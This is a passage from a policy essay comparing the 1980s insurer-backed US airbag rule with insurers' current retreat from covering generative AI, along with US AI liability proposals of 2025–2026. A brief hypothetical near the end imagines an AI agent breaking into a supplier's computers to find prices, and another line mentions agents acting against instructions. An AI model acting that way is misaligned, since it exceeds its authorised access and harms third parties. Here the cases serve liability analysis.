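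The White House published a light-touch framework for that legislation in March 2026. Within days, conservative organisations including the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation launched the Alliance for a Better Future to press for tougher rules. They planned to spend at least eight figures that year, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. The campaigners' budget was larger than NMHC's entire federal lobbying spending in 2024, although bootleggers are supposed to supply the money in such coalitions. The announcement did not name the donors, so some may have had commercial interests.

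A House draft in June 2026 proposed three years of preemption, down from ten in the original moratorium and five in Blackburn's compromise. By December, members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set minimum standards without overriding stronger state laws, the policy publication Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None has passed. RealPage's free-speech lawsuit is a more immediate threat to New York's law on rent-setting software than any of these proposals.

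## Car insurers and the American airbag rule

In the 1980s, American car insurers defended a safety rule that prevented injuries they might otherwise have had to pay for. Their interest was broader than that of the landlords and musicians who took sides on the 2025 moratorium because of a few state laws that affected them. The airbag rule required new cars to protect people automatically in a crash, with either airbags or self-fastening seat belts. Officials called these devices passive restraints, and carmakers resisted the requirement for most of two decades.

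*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) gives a detailed account of the fight. Albaum was an officer of an insurer that supported airbags and, until 1991, a director of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' research body, which also supported his book. He does not claim to be neutral, but he reports several facts that embarrass his own side.

### From seat belts to airbags

The US Department of Transportation required seat belts in new cars in 1967, but few people wore them. In 1970 the head of its road safety agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said that 20 to 30% of people wore lap belts and about 4% wore shoulder belts. The agency had proposed a passive-restraint rule in 1969, with airbags in mind, and issued one in November 1970.

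Carmakers warned from the beginning that airbags could hurt children. At a hearing in August 1969, General Motors (GM) described a test in which an inflating airbag hit a dummy of a six-year-old that was resting against the instrument panel with lethal force. Ford reported a similar danger to standing children the next year. Yet GM also offered to make airbags standard in its 1975 models, and its president disliked seat belts.

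Ford preferred the ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. In April 1971, Ford executives Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca complained to President Richard Nixon, who was secretly taping the meeting. "Safety has really killed all our business," Iacocca told him, according to Cook's *The case for (some) regulation, part 2*. Mother Jones (1977) reported that Henry Ford II gave nearly $50,000 to Nixon's re-election campaign soon after the company lobbied for the interlock. The government then postponed the requirement for passive restraints, such as airbags, until August 1975 and allowed interlocks in the meantime. Drivers hated interlocks, and in 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring them. One transportation secretary suspended the passive-restraint requirement in 1976, and the next revived it in 1977.

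The 1977 rule was due to cover large cars from the 1982 model year and all cars by 1984. It let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA expected airbags in 60% of new cars and thought these passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, mostly belts that owners could unhook and leave unhooked.

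The Reagan administration withdrew the rule in October 1981 to help a struggling car industry. Raymond Peck, the new head of NHTSA, argued that the rule would cost about $1 billion a year and might barely increase seat belt use. Joan Claybrook of the consumer group Public Citizen had already objected that this logic let carmakers decide the matter, since they could offer the worst possible system and then point to its failure.

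The companies that made airbags had the most obvious financial interest in the rule, but they barely defended it. At the 1981 hearings, several of them avoided supporting the rule and asked the agency only to encourage airbags. They sold to carmakers and could not risk offending them. Using Yandle's theory to predict the loudest supporters from expected profits would have given the wrong answer for these firms.

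### What insurers had to gain

A car insurer pays for people its customers injure and, if the policy includes medical cover, for the customers' own injuries. Health insurers, employers, taxpayers and the victims pay the rest. Suppose an insurer covers a million cars, expects $100 a year in injury claims on each, and charges $110 for that part of the policy. If airbags cut the claims to $90 and the premium stays the same, the insurer's margin doubles to $20 a car, an extra $10 million a year in total.

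Competitors or state regulators will eventually force the premium down. If insurers usually charge 10% more than their expected claims, the new premium will be $99 and the margin $9, slightly less than before airbags. The insurer therefore gains until the premium falls, and drivers get most of the benefit afterwards. The insurer also gains only if its policies cover the losses that are prevented, so it matters whether insurers cover or exclude harm done by AI.

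State Farm, the largest car insurer, told NHTSA that it would give discounts for airbags only once its own claims records justified them. It kept this policy until 1988, although competitors such as Nationwide had offered discounts years earlier. The government's lawyers argued in court that if State Farm was too unsure of the benefits to cut its prices, the agency could be unsure too. State Farm replied that it expected savings but could not yet predict their size.

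Airbags may have saved insurers little money. Insurers that cover damage to the car also pay to replace an airbag after a crash, which the government estimated would cost $800. In 1988, when few cars had airbags, NHTSA and an affiliate of IIHS both reported that airbags had made no real difference to insurers' injury costs, according to Albaum. State Farm is also a mutual company, owned by its policyholders, with no outside shareholders to enrich. Money was a real motive, but it probably doesn't explain the whole campaign.

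Persuasion within the industry also partly explains the insurers' support. Allstate was the only car insurer to comment on the 1970 proposal, and it suggested starting with the front passenger seat alone. But William Haddon, a doctor and the first head of the federal safety agency, was by then president of IIHS. He believed that automatic protection was better than relying on people to buckle up, and over the following decade he convinced State Farm's general counsel and safety specialists. In Shogren's model, bootleggers pay Baptists to win over legislators. Haddon, whom the insurers paid, filled the Baptist role but also won over the insurers themselves.

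The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) gave the campaign for the airbag rule a research staff, a newsletter and a place for sympathetic officials to speak. A group of insurers supported cost-benefit studies by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who in 1981 estimated the rule's net benefit at $2.5 billion. Insurers also had claims data, which consumer groups could not have collected themselves, and it later showed how airbags performed in real crashes. In 1994, for example, State Farm's researchers examined 2,818 cases in which airbags had inflated. In crashes that did at least $5,000 of damage, drivers whose airbags inflated were 35% less likely to suffer moderate or severe injuries than drivers who had only seat belts.

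### The State Farm decision

Allstate had championed airbags for nearly a decade, but its chairman did not want to lead an attack on the Reagan administration's decision. State Farm led the lawsuit instead. Its general counsel persuaded the chief executive by arguing that the rule would improve public health and save the company money. The National Association of Independent Insurers also sued. The heading of the appeal, *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation*, lists a car owners' group and several individuals alongside the insurers.

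The insurers won in the Court of Appeals in 1982 and in the Supreme Court in June 1983. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, explained that the agency had overlooked an obvious alternative, which was to require airbags if drivers were going to unhook their automatic belts. The agency's statement did not contain a single sentence about that option. All nine justices agreed on this point, which the insurers' trade association had pressed in its brief to the Court of Appeals.

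Five of the nine justices also thought that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reconnected, keeps working until somebody unhooks it again, so a driver who doesn't bother to touch it stays protected.

The decision set a test for any agency that drops a safety rule. The agency may change its mind, and judges may not replace its judgement with their own. But it must examine the evidence, explain how the facts led to its decision, and give more explanation than it might need if it had never regulated. Doubt about a rule's benefits can justify dropping it, but the agency has to explain what the evidence shows and why it is acting before it has more. Its lawyers can't supply missing reasons later. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four justices who dissented on seat belts, wrote that the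 election of a new president was a reasonable basis for weighing costs and benefits again.

The justices only sent the matter back to the agency, although State Farm's website describes the decision as restoring the federal rules. The agency could still have dropped the requirement if it gave better reasons, but James Burnley, the department's general counsel at the time, later told Albaum that the hurdles were too high for officials simply to rewrite their justification.

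### The carmakers' campaign for seat-belt laws

Elizabeth Dole, the new transportation secretary, issued a compromise in July 1984. Carmakers had to put passive restraints in 10% of cars built after September 1986, 25% a year later, 40% the year after that, and all cars from September 1989. An airbag for the driver earned extra credit towards the quotas. But under a clause that airbag supporters called the trapdoor, the requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the country's population had passed suitable laws requiring people to wear seat belts.

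Carmakers founded Traffic Safety Now to campaign for state seat-belt laws. According to Roos in History.com, GM and Chrysler executives appealed directly to state legislators. They included Iacocca, who had moved from Ford to Chrysler. An Illinois lawmaker said, "I haven't seen a bill this heavily lobbied in a long time."

The carmakers had an obvious reason to prefer these laws. Their cars already had belts, while airbags would add $320 to the price of a car by the government's estimate and about $800 by theirs. But there was also a good safety argument for belts. The department estimated that belt laws in every state would save about 6,700 lives a year if 70% of people complied and about 3,200 if only 40% did, compared with about 6,200 for airbags alone once every car had them. Belt laws could also start saving lives immediately, whereas it would take many years for cars with airbags to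 replace those already on the road.

Only New York had a law requiring seat belt use when Dole announced the compromise. By March 1987, at least 23 more states and the District of Columbia had passed one, and the laws covered about 70% of the population, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*. A survey of drivers in 19 cities found that belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987 and 51% in 1991. Some of the later increase came from automatic belts, but the carmakers' campaign almost certainly saved many lives, even though its backers were trying to defeat another safety rule.

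State seat belt laws covered the two-thirds of Americans needed to cancel the federal airbag rule, but the insurers and their allies made sure that most of the laws did not count. Dole's conditions included a fine of at least $25 and a provision that unbelted victims could receive lower damages. The National Safety Council's Washington representative said openly that the council would lobby for laws whose wording protected the federal rule. New Jersey capped its fine at $20. Illinois prohibited lower damages for unbelted victims, although such reductions would have saved liability insurers money. California's law included a clause, which State Farm's law firm had brought into the negotiations, that would have cancelled the law if the government counted it towards the two-thirds.

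These tactics preserved the federal airbag rule but helped weaken state seat-belt laws that could have saved lives sooner. Many states also let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence. By the end of 1986, only eight of the 25 states with belt laws let police stop drivers solely for not wearing a belt, and IIHS's own surveys found higher belt use in those states. Albaum attributes the weak enforcement partly to insurers and consumer groups. In Canada, where police enforced belt laws more strictly, 92% of drivers wore belts by 1994.

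Insurers also went to court over the clause that would cancel the rule if enough states required seat belts. In 1986 the court ruled in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Dole* that the challenge was premature because the clause might never take effect. By then Ford was asking the government to keep accepting cars with an airbag for the driver and an ordinary belt for the passenger, because it had not solved the danger that passenger airbags posed to children. In return it promised to install driver airbags in large numbers. The IIHS board supported Ford, but Claybrook and the head of the Center for Auto Safety thought the company was exaggerating the difficulties. In 1987 the government agreed to the extension until September 1993, the limit IIHS had suggested.

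Demand for airbags soon exceeded what the rule required. Chrysler announced in 1988 that it would make them standard, and its publicity presented Iacocca, once a bitter opponent of airbags, as an old dog who had learned new tricks. In 1990 two Chryslers collided head-on in Virginia and both drivers walked away. In December 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars and light trucks by the 1999 model year. Carmakers objected mainly to the timetable and to Congress's choice of a specific technology, while the insurers took no position. By the 1994 model year, 91% of passenger car models had airbags.

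### The deaths that airbags caused

NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 American lives between 1987 and 2017. Early airbags also killed people in minor crashes, and by June 1998 the agency had linked 105 deaths to them. Sixty-one were infants or children in the front seat, most of them unrestrained or in rear-facing infant seats. Another 40 were drivers, including 30 women, many of them short. In 1996 IIHS reported that passenger airbags reduced deaths among front passengers by 18% in frontal crashes, but that deaths among children under ten were 33% higher than expected.

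The government's crash test contributed to these deaths. Because the rule required automatic protection, a car hitting a barrier at 30 miles an hour had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. An unbelted person moves forward quickly, so the airbag has to be large and inflate very fast. It may hit a small driver close to the wheel, or a child close to the dashboard, while it is still expanding with dangerous force. A belt holds people back and gives a smaller or gentler airbag time to work. Many European airbags were 30 to 50% smaller, and small studies of crashes there did not find the serious problems that occurred in the United States. In 1997 NHTSA allowed a less demanding test, and carmakers made their airbags less forceful.

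The agency proposed the 30-mile-an-hour test in May 1970, before any insurer had commented on it. But for more than a decade, Haddon and the insurers defended the principle behind it, that a car should protect people who refuse to wear belts. In 1983 Ford proposed testing airbags only with belted dummies. There was a good reason to refuse when six in seven drivers wore no belt, because a weaker airbag would have protected most people less. By 1991 half of drivers wore belts, largely because of laws the carmakers had promoted, and the case for such forceful airbags was much weaker.

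IIHS is easier to blame for opposing a warning label in 1992. Carmakers had asked for a label saying that an airbag could seriously injure or kill someone close to the steering wheel. The institute argued that sitting so close was dangerous in any crash and that the carmakers had not shown a need for the label. A year later it reported the deaths of five or six drivers and two children.

Responsibility for the children's deaths is more widely shared. Carmakers had known of the danger since 1969 but repeatedly said it could be solved, and in the 1990s none cited it as a reason to hold back passenger airbags that customers wanted. The department acknowledged in 1984 that it could not rule out deaths among children. The insurers, though self-interested, were more cautious on this question than their Baptist allies. They had supported giving Ford more time to work on the problem, which the leading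 consumer advocates opposed.

### Without the insurers

Somebody else would probably have sued in 1981 if the insurers had not. Car owners were already among the petitioners, and New York State later took a case against the 1984 rule to the Supreme Court without the insurers. The agency's failure to discuss an airbag requirement was serious enough for another good lawyer to notice. But a smaller group would have had fewer resources for a case that lasted almost two years, and losing would have ended the rule for the rest of Reagan's presidency.

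Airbags would still have reached American cars. Mercedes-Benz was selling them in the United States before Dole's rule, and Peck had helped arrange a government order for 5,000 Fords with driver airbags. Airbags later spread through much of Europe without being required, although Albaum attributes this to their success in America. But ordinary buyers were slower to want them. Ford had sold fewer than 1,500 cars with the optional airbag by May 1987, when it cost $815, and GM had earlier dropped its own plans because it thought airbags would not sell at $1,100. Airbags would therefore probably have been delayed by at least several years.

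Seat-belt laws might have been delayed even longer if the 1981 withdrawal had survived in court, because carmakers would not have faced a federal rule in 1984. States were already passing laws on child seats and drunk driving, and New York had passed its seat-belt law before Dole announced her compromise. But attempts elsewhere had failed for years, and most of the other seat-belt laws came only once carmakers had a federal rule to escape.

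## Insurers and liability for AI harm

State Farm defended the airbag rule because its policies covered injuries that airbags could prevent. Insurers may also have to pay when a business they cover harms someone through its use of AI. But an insurer can respond to a new hazard without fighting for a law against it, by charging for the hazard or by writing an exclusion, a clause that removes a class of loss from the policy.

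How much an insurer cares about AI safety depends on whether its policies cover AI mistakes, because a law that prevents those mistakes saves it money only if they are covered. Even an insurer that covers AI would not want the risk to disappear, since businesses buy liability insurance only if somebody might sue them. It would prefer mistakes to be common enough that customers worry about them and regular enough that it can predict them.

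Generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, is not yet regular enough, and many insurers have started to exclude it.

### The new exclusions

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so a policy that covered injuries generally also covered those caused by a chatbot. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, compares this "silent" coverage to that of early cyberattacks, when insurers paid for losses they had not factored into premiums.

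In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that protects a business against claims by customers and other outsiders. ISO's parent company, Verisk, described them to Insurance Journal. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the coverage for products a business has sold and work it has finished.

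If a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts and the customer has an allergic reaction, CG 40 47 would exclude the bodily injury claim, while CG 40 48 would leave it covered. If the chatbot instead invents a criminal record for the owner of a rival restaurant, both would exclude the resulting claim.

The exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI are harder to apply when a person has reviewed the AI's work. For example, an employee might use a chatbot to draft assembly instructions for a shelf, which a manager then checks and approves. If the shelf collapses and injures someone, a court would have to decide whether the injury arose out of the chatbot or the manager's carelessness. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that there was no leading case yet. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes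 over coverage.

The insurer W.R. Berkley had gone further in 2025 with what the industry calls an absolute exclusion. In policies that protect a company's directors, its professional work and the people who run its employee benefit plans, it removes coverage for claims over the use or development of AI, the company's AI policies and procedures, and even a failure to notice that someone else's content came from an AI system. It would probably remove coverage for a shareholder's suit against directors who had no plan to control AI. W.R. Berkley is still adopting AI itself, which its chief executive discussed on an October 2026 earnings call, as Hemenway (2026) reported in *WR Berkley CEO Shares Insights on AI Adoption During Q3 Call*.

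Most states require insurers to file new policy wording with a regulator. AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley were among the first to file AI exclusions, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which cites the Financial Times. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims over generative AI would probably increase, but told the newspaper it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also filed. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

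That percentage shows that regulators seldom objected, but without the number of requests it can't show how much cover has disappeared. Approval also permits an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO wording at Verisk, said in the summer of 2026 that he did not know how many insurers had adopted it. By September the wording was on thousands of policies, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The United States has about six million businesses with employees, so thousands of policies may still be a small share.

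Competition could slow the spread of AI exclusions, since a business that uses AI everywhere will prefer an insurer that still covers it. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle is probably right, but brokers make their money by arranging cover, so they have little to sell when insurers refuse it.

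### Why insurers withdraw

An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss, should expect to pay $10 million a year (1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million).

If the losses are independent, the total will usually be close to the average of $10 million. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year strays from the average, is $1 million times the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about $3.1 million. An insurer with $20 million available could pay every claim in all but one or two years in a thousand.

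Now suppose all 1,000 businesses rely on the same AI model, and the only risk is a failure of that model, which would hit them all at once. The expected loss is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other year.

The difference matters because an insurer has to keep money in reserve for bad years, and investors want a return on it. Suppose this costs 8% a year. With independent losses the insurer needs about $10 million beyond its expected claims, which costs $0.8 million, so it could break even by charging each customer $10,800. To be sure of paying when the shared model fails, it needs an extra $990 million, at a cost of $79 million a year. The break-even price becomes about $89,000 for a 1% chance of receiving $1 million, and no sensible business would buy that. (A real insurer would do somewhat better, because the same reserve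 can also stand behind policies on hurricanes and fires, which are unlikely to strike in the same year.)

Kevin Kalinich, who runs the cyber business of the broker Aon, said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million when one company's AI agent misfires, but not an upstream failure that causes a thousand losses at once. *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, the Tom's Hardware article that quotes him, also reports that Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but excludes any that could be "widespread". Its customers would therefore bear the losses from a shared failure.

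Insurers also lack the records they would need to estimate the 1%. Lawsuits are the most visible evidence, and a study by the broker Gallagher found almost eleven times as many AI-related suits in 2025 as in 2021. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, notes that the figures came from Testudo, which underwrites AI risks and so benefits if businesses worry about them. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and claims over privacy and similar personal harms 10.2%, all of which are ordinary commercial disputes. The insurers' retreat is therefore weak evidence about catastrophes, although safety campaigners may be tempted to cite it as a professional judgment of how dangerous AI is.

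A business without cover has more reason to be careful, since it pays for its own mistakes. But it can lose no more than it owns. If a company with $5 million in assets causes $50 million of harm, its victims go without $45 million, which the company had little reason to worry about beforehand. Many businesses may not know they have lost cover. Fenwick warns that insurers are also narrowing definitions and revising basic forms, so a company with several policies may find that none of them covers a particular claim. Some new cover exists, but it can be limited. QBE, an Australian insurer, will pay fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of the policy's limit, or $250,000 on a $10 million policy.

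In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) argues that the government should help build a market for AI insurance so that businesses will adopt the technology faster. Other writers want insurers to return to the market for the sake of safety.

### Insurance as a private regulator

Insurers can set conditions for covering AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that insurers demand proof of good practice before they offer full cover. A business would have to show how it checks its data, tests for bias, monitors its systems and responds to incidents. Businesses with better controls would pay less. Such conditions could apply to businesses that frontier AI laws don't cover, and insurers can revise them at each policy renewal, whereas a legislature may take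 years to amend a statute.

An insured company's financial incentive to take precautions against AI harm depends on how much they lower its premium. Suppose precautions would cost a company $20,000 a year and reduce the expected harm from its AI systems from $100,000 to $50,000, so they are worth taking. If the insurer notices the improvement and lowers the premium by $50,000, the company will take them. If the insurer can't tell a careful company from a careless one, the premium stays the same and the company doesn't recover the $20,000.

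Supporters of the idea point to insurance against cyberattacks. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*, insurers grew nervous in the 2010s about a risk they could not assess, and as a result, safety measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, became standard.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw the opposite lesson from the same market in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers didn't know how often they happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. Claims for ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until it pays, jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers that had not expected this doubled or tripled many premiums.

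Insurers also could not measure how well a customer protected itself. They relied on long questionnaires that missed technical details, and they hesitated to inspect more closely because customers could go to a less demanding competitor. They therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, which gave customers no discount for taking precautions. Insurers learned little from their own claims either, because the lawyers they hired to oversee investigations sometimes kept quiet about which safeguards had been in place, for fear that the information would come out in a lawsuit.

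Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI. A victim of a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used an AI model. Few insurers employ people who can audit AI models, and experts agree on little beyond the general value of testing, audits and transparency. Insurers might then do what many did in cybersecurity and help customers limit their legal exposure, with safeguards that would help defend a lawsuit but prevent little harm.

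The two accounts of cyber insurance can be reconciled. Although insurers could not judge a customer's security as a whole, they could spread multi-factor authentication through a questionnaire because it is a single measure that a customer either has or doesn't. AI safety has no equivalent measure yet, least of all against the dangers that frontier laws address. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may do well with self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide. State Farm had the same advantage when it studied crashes involving airbags. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks.

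The OECD essay also warns that an insurer's approval could make an AI system look safer than it is. Before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complicated mortgage investments that they could not assess, and the guarantees had the same effect.

Liability can still be useful when the insurance market is weak. A very large developer can pay most claims from its own funds, so the threat of a lawsuit may make it careful even if no insurer will cover it. The threat weakens only when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth, as it might in a catastrophe. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather require companies to report risks and incidents, as California's SB 53 does. They argue that cyber incident reporting could have become mandatory twenty years earlier if regulators had not relied on insurers to collect the data.

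### What insurers have asked lawmakers for

In 2020 the European Parliament called for a law that would require operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance and make them strictly liable, meaning that a victim would not have to prove fault. Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers' associations, argued against compulsory cover, although a simple reading of Yandle's theory would predict support, since the law would have forced customers to buy the industry's product. Compulsory insurance usually comes with minimum terms, so insurers could have had to cover a failure shared by a thousand customers, with no right to exclude it.

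The European Commission proposed a milder AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their cases and left the question of compulsory insurance to a later review. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, and the Parliament declined to challenge the decision, Tech Policy Press reported.

Insurers also use AI to set prices, detect fraud and process claims, and in this role their interests resemble those of the landlords who use rent-setting software. The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. Insurance Europe opposed this classification while the law was being negotiated, saying that existing insurance rules protected customers. The final text does not include car and home insurance in the high-risk category.

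In the United States, the argument takes place mostly in the states, which regulate insurance under an arrangement Congress confirmed in 1945. In 2021, Colorado passed a law barring insurers from using algorithms and outside data in ways that unfairly discriminate. Its broader 2024 law on AI in important decisions treated insurers as compliant if they followed the insurance rules. When state insurance commissioners considered a model law on insurers' use of AI in 2025, the industry's trade groups said it was premature.

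The proposed 2025 federal moratorium on enforcing state AI rules covered any statistical score that influences a decision, so it could have freed insurers from state limits on their pricing models. But insurers generally defend state regulation against federal control, and the moratorium would have set an awkward precedent for them. State insurance commissioners objected to it, which fits the pattern of officials protecting their own powers.

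American property and car insurers have long campaigned for limits on liability lawsuits. Their main trade group, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, blames rising premiums on what it calls "legal system abuse." New liability for AI would create demand for new policies, but it would also increase claims on policies that insurers have already sold without an AI exclusion. Insurers would therefore do best if the new liability took effect after they had added exclusions to their policies.

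None of these requests concerns frontier AI laws such as SB 53. Other kinds of groups press for those laws. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and many others in a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that leaves stronger state laws in place. Public Citizen, an ally of the insurers over airbags, also signed. Insurers would benefit from the audits, which would supply evidence about risk that they have been unable to collect themselves. But an insurer that has already excluded AI from its coverage can wait to see whether other groups secure these measures.

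### SB 813 and the trial lawyers

Lawmakers can also use protection from lawsuits as a reward. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares ordinary liability with immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose more about their systems. Its third option is a no-fault scheme that would compensate victims regardless of who was to blame.

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025. As first proposed, the bill would have had the state attorney general license private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI systems that met them. Certification was voluntary, but the bill would have rewarded it by giving developers a defence in court if a certified system injured somebody or damaged property.

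The bill's sponsor (in California, the outside group that promotes a bill) was Fathom, a nonprofit that hoped to become one of the certifiers. Fathom may have sincerely believed that expert private bodies would keep up with AI better than a government agency, but the bill would also have created the market Fathom wanted to enter.

Under this arrangement, developers would choose their certifier and presumably pay it. A certificate from a certifier that rejected one system in fifty would provide the same defence as a certificate from one that rejected one in five, so developers would have an obvious reason to choose the more lenient certifier. The attorney general could revoke a lax certifier's licence, but only after noticing the problem, perhaps because people had been hurt. An insurer that certified a system and also had to pay for its failures would have a stronger reason to be strict.

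Consumer lawyers opposed the liability shield. They normally work for a share of what their clients win, often about a third, so a shield that ended a case early would cost the lawyer money as well as the client. This makes trial lawyers natural allies of safety campaigners who want developers to fear lawsuits.

Lawyers' profit can also make a liability rule work. Suppose a faulty AI agent takes $50 from each of 100,000 people. No lawyer would take a $50 case, and few victims would bother to bring one alone. A class action would combine the claims into one case worth $5 million, and a lawyer who could earn a third of that would have reason to take it. Because private lawyers bring the case, the state spends very little on enforcement.

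A no-fault fund, which would compensate victims without a lawsuit, might pay injured people sooner and more reliably than the courts. It would also leave much less for lawyers, so campaigners who wanted such a fund could not count on their support. Lawyers also have more to gain from harms that are common and easy to prove than from preventing a disaster that would bankrupt the defendant.

Later amendments to SB 813 removed the defence and would have had a new state commission approve the certifiers. Removing the defence met the lawyers' main objection and protected victims' right to sue. It also took away developers' best reason to seek voluntary certification, which would then have brought them little beyond publicity.

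### The federal arguments of 2026

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would have given AI developers a conditional shield from liability if they disclosed how they trained their models and what the models were meant to do, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The AI LEAD Act would instead apply product liability law to AI. Federal and state attorneys general or private parties could sue on grounds including defective design and failure to warn, according to a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee.

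The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wrote a model bill that goes much further. It would make frontier developers strictly liable, permit class actions, forbid contracts that force victims into private arbitration, and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. All these clauses make developers more likely to pay for harm they cause, so they do not show that lawyers have distorted the proposal, even though trial lawyers would benefit from them. A better sign of distortion would be a clause that raised legal fees without increasing what developers could expect to pay.

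The model bill also voids contracts in which others promise to cover a frontier developer's liability costs. This addresses the dispute that matters most to industries outside technology, which is whether the developer or the deployer should pay. Otherwise, a developer with strong bargaining power could accept liability under the law and use its contracts to pass the costs to its customers.

The Trump administration's position has shifted. Its March 2026 legislative framework recommended that states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026). Two days earlier, Senator Blackburn, whose defection had helped to sink the moratorium, released a draft of nearly 300 pages that would create new AI liability and preempt state AI frameworks. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring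 sweeping changes to AI liability* (2026) advised the law firm's clients that many state laws might still survive. A Senate draft in September combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

By October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, were arguing that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. The main difficulty is that courts have few precedents on how careful developers must be or on who pays when an AI agent acts against instructions (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Relying on existing law therefore leaves these questions to years of litigation, which companies that dislike regulation may find acceptable.

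Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

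In November the president's AI task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that companies would report more AI incidents. A month earlier, it had threatened developers with consequences for failing to report them. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, calls the new approach a carrot in place of a stick. The advice applied to agency penalties and would not stop victims from suing. It might produce some of the incident data that insurers and regulators lack, but only if agencies shared the reports.

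The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act takes the firmest position on who should pay for AI harm, as it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced its outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the liability regime ambitious and judge the draft the strongest of the three frontier bills before Congress, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

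Suppose a wholesaler tells an AI agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to find them. Today the supplier might sue the wholesaler, the developer or both, without being certain which was at fault. Under the draft, the supplier would have a claim against the developer.

Many insurers would benefit from that rule. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. If the supplier's insurer paid $2 million for the damage, it could pursue the developer for that amount, and the wholesaler's insurer might not have to pay anything. The developer's own insurers would be worse off. Insurers that cover ordinary businesses have a financial interest in developer liability, much like State Farm's interest in airbags, though each new AI exclusion weakens that interest.

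## Coal producers, miners and the 1977 scrubber rule

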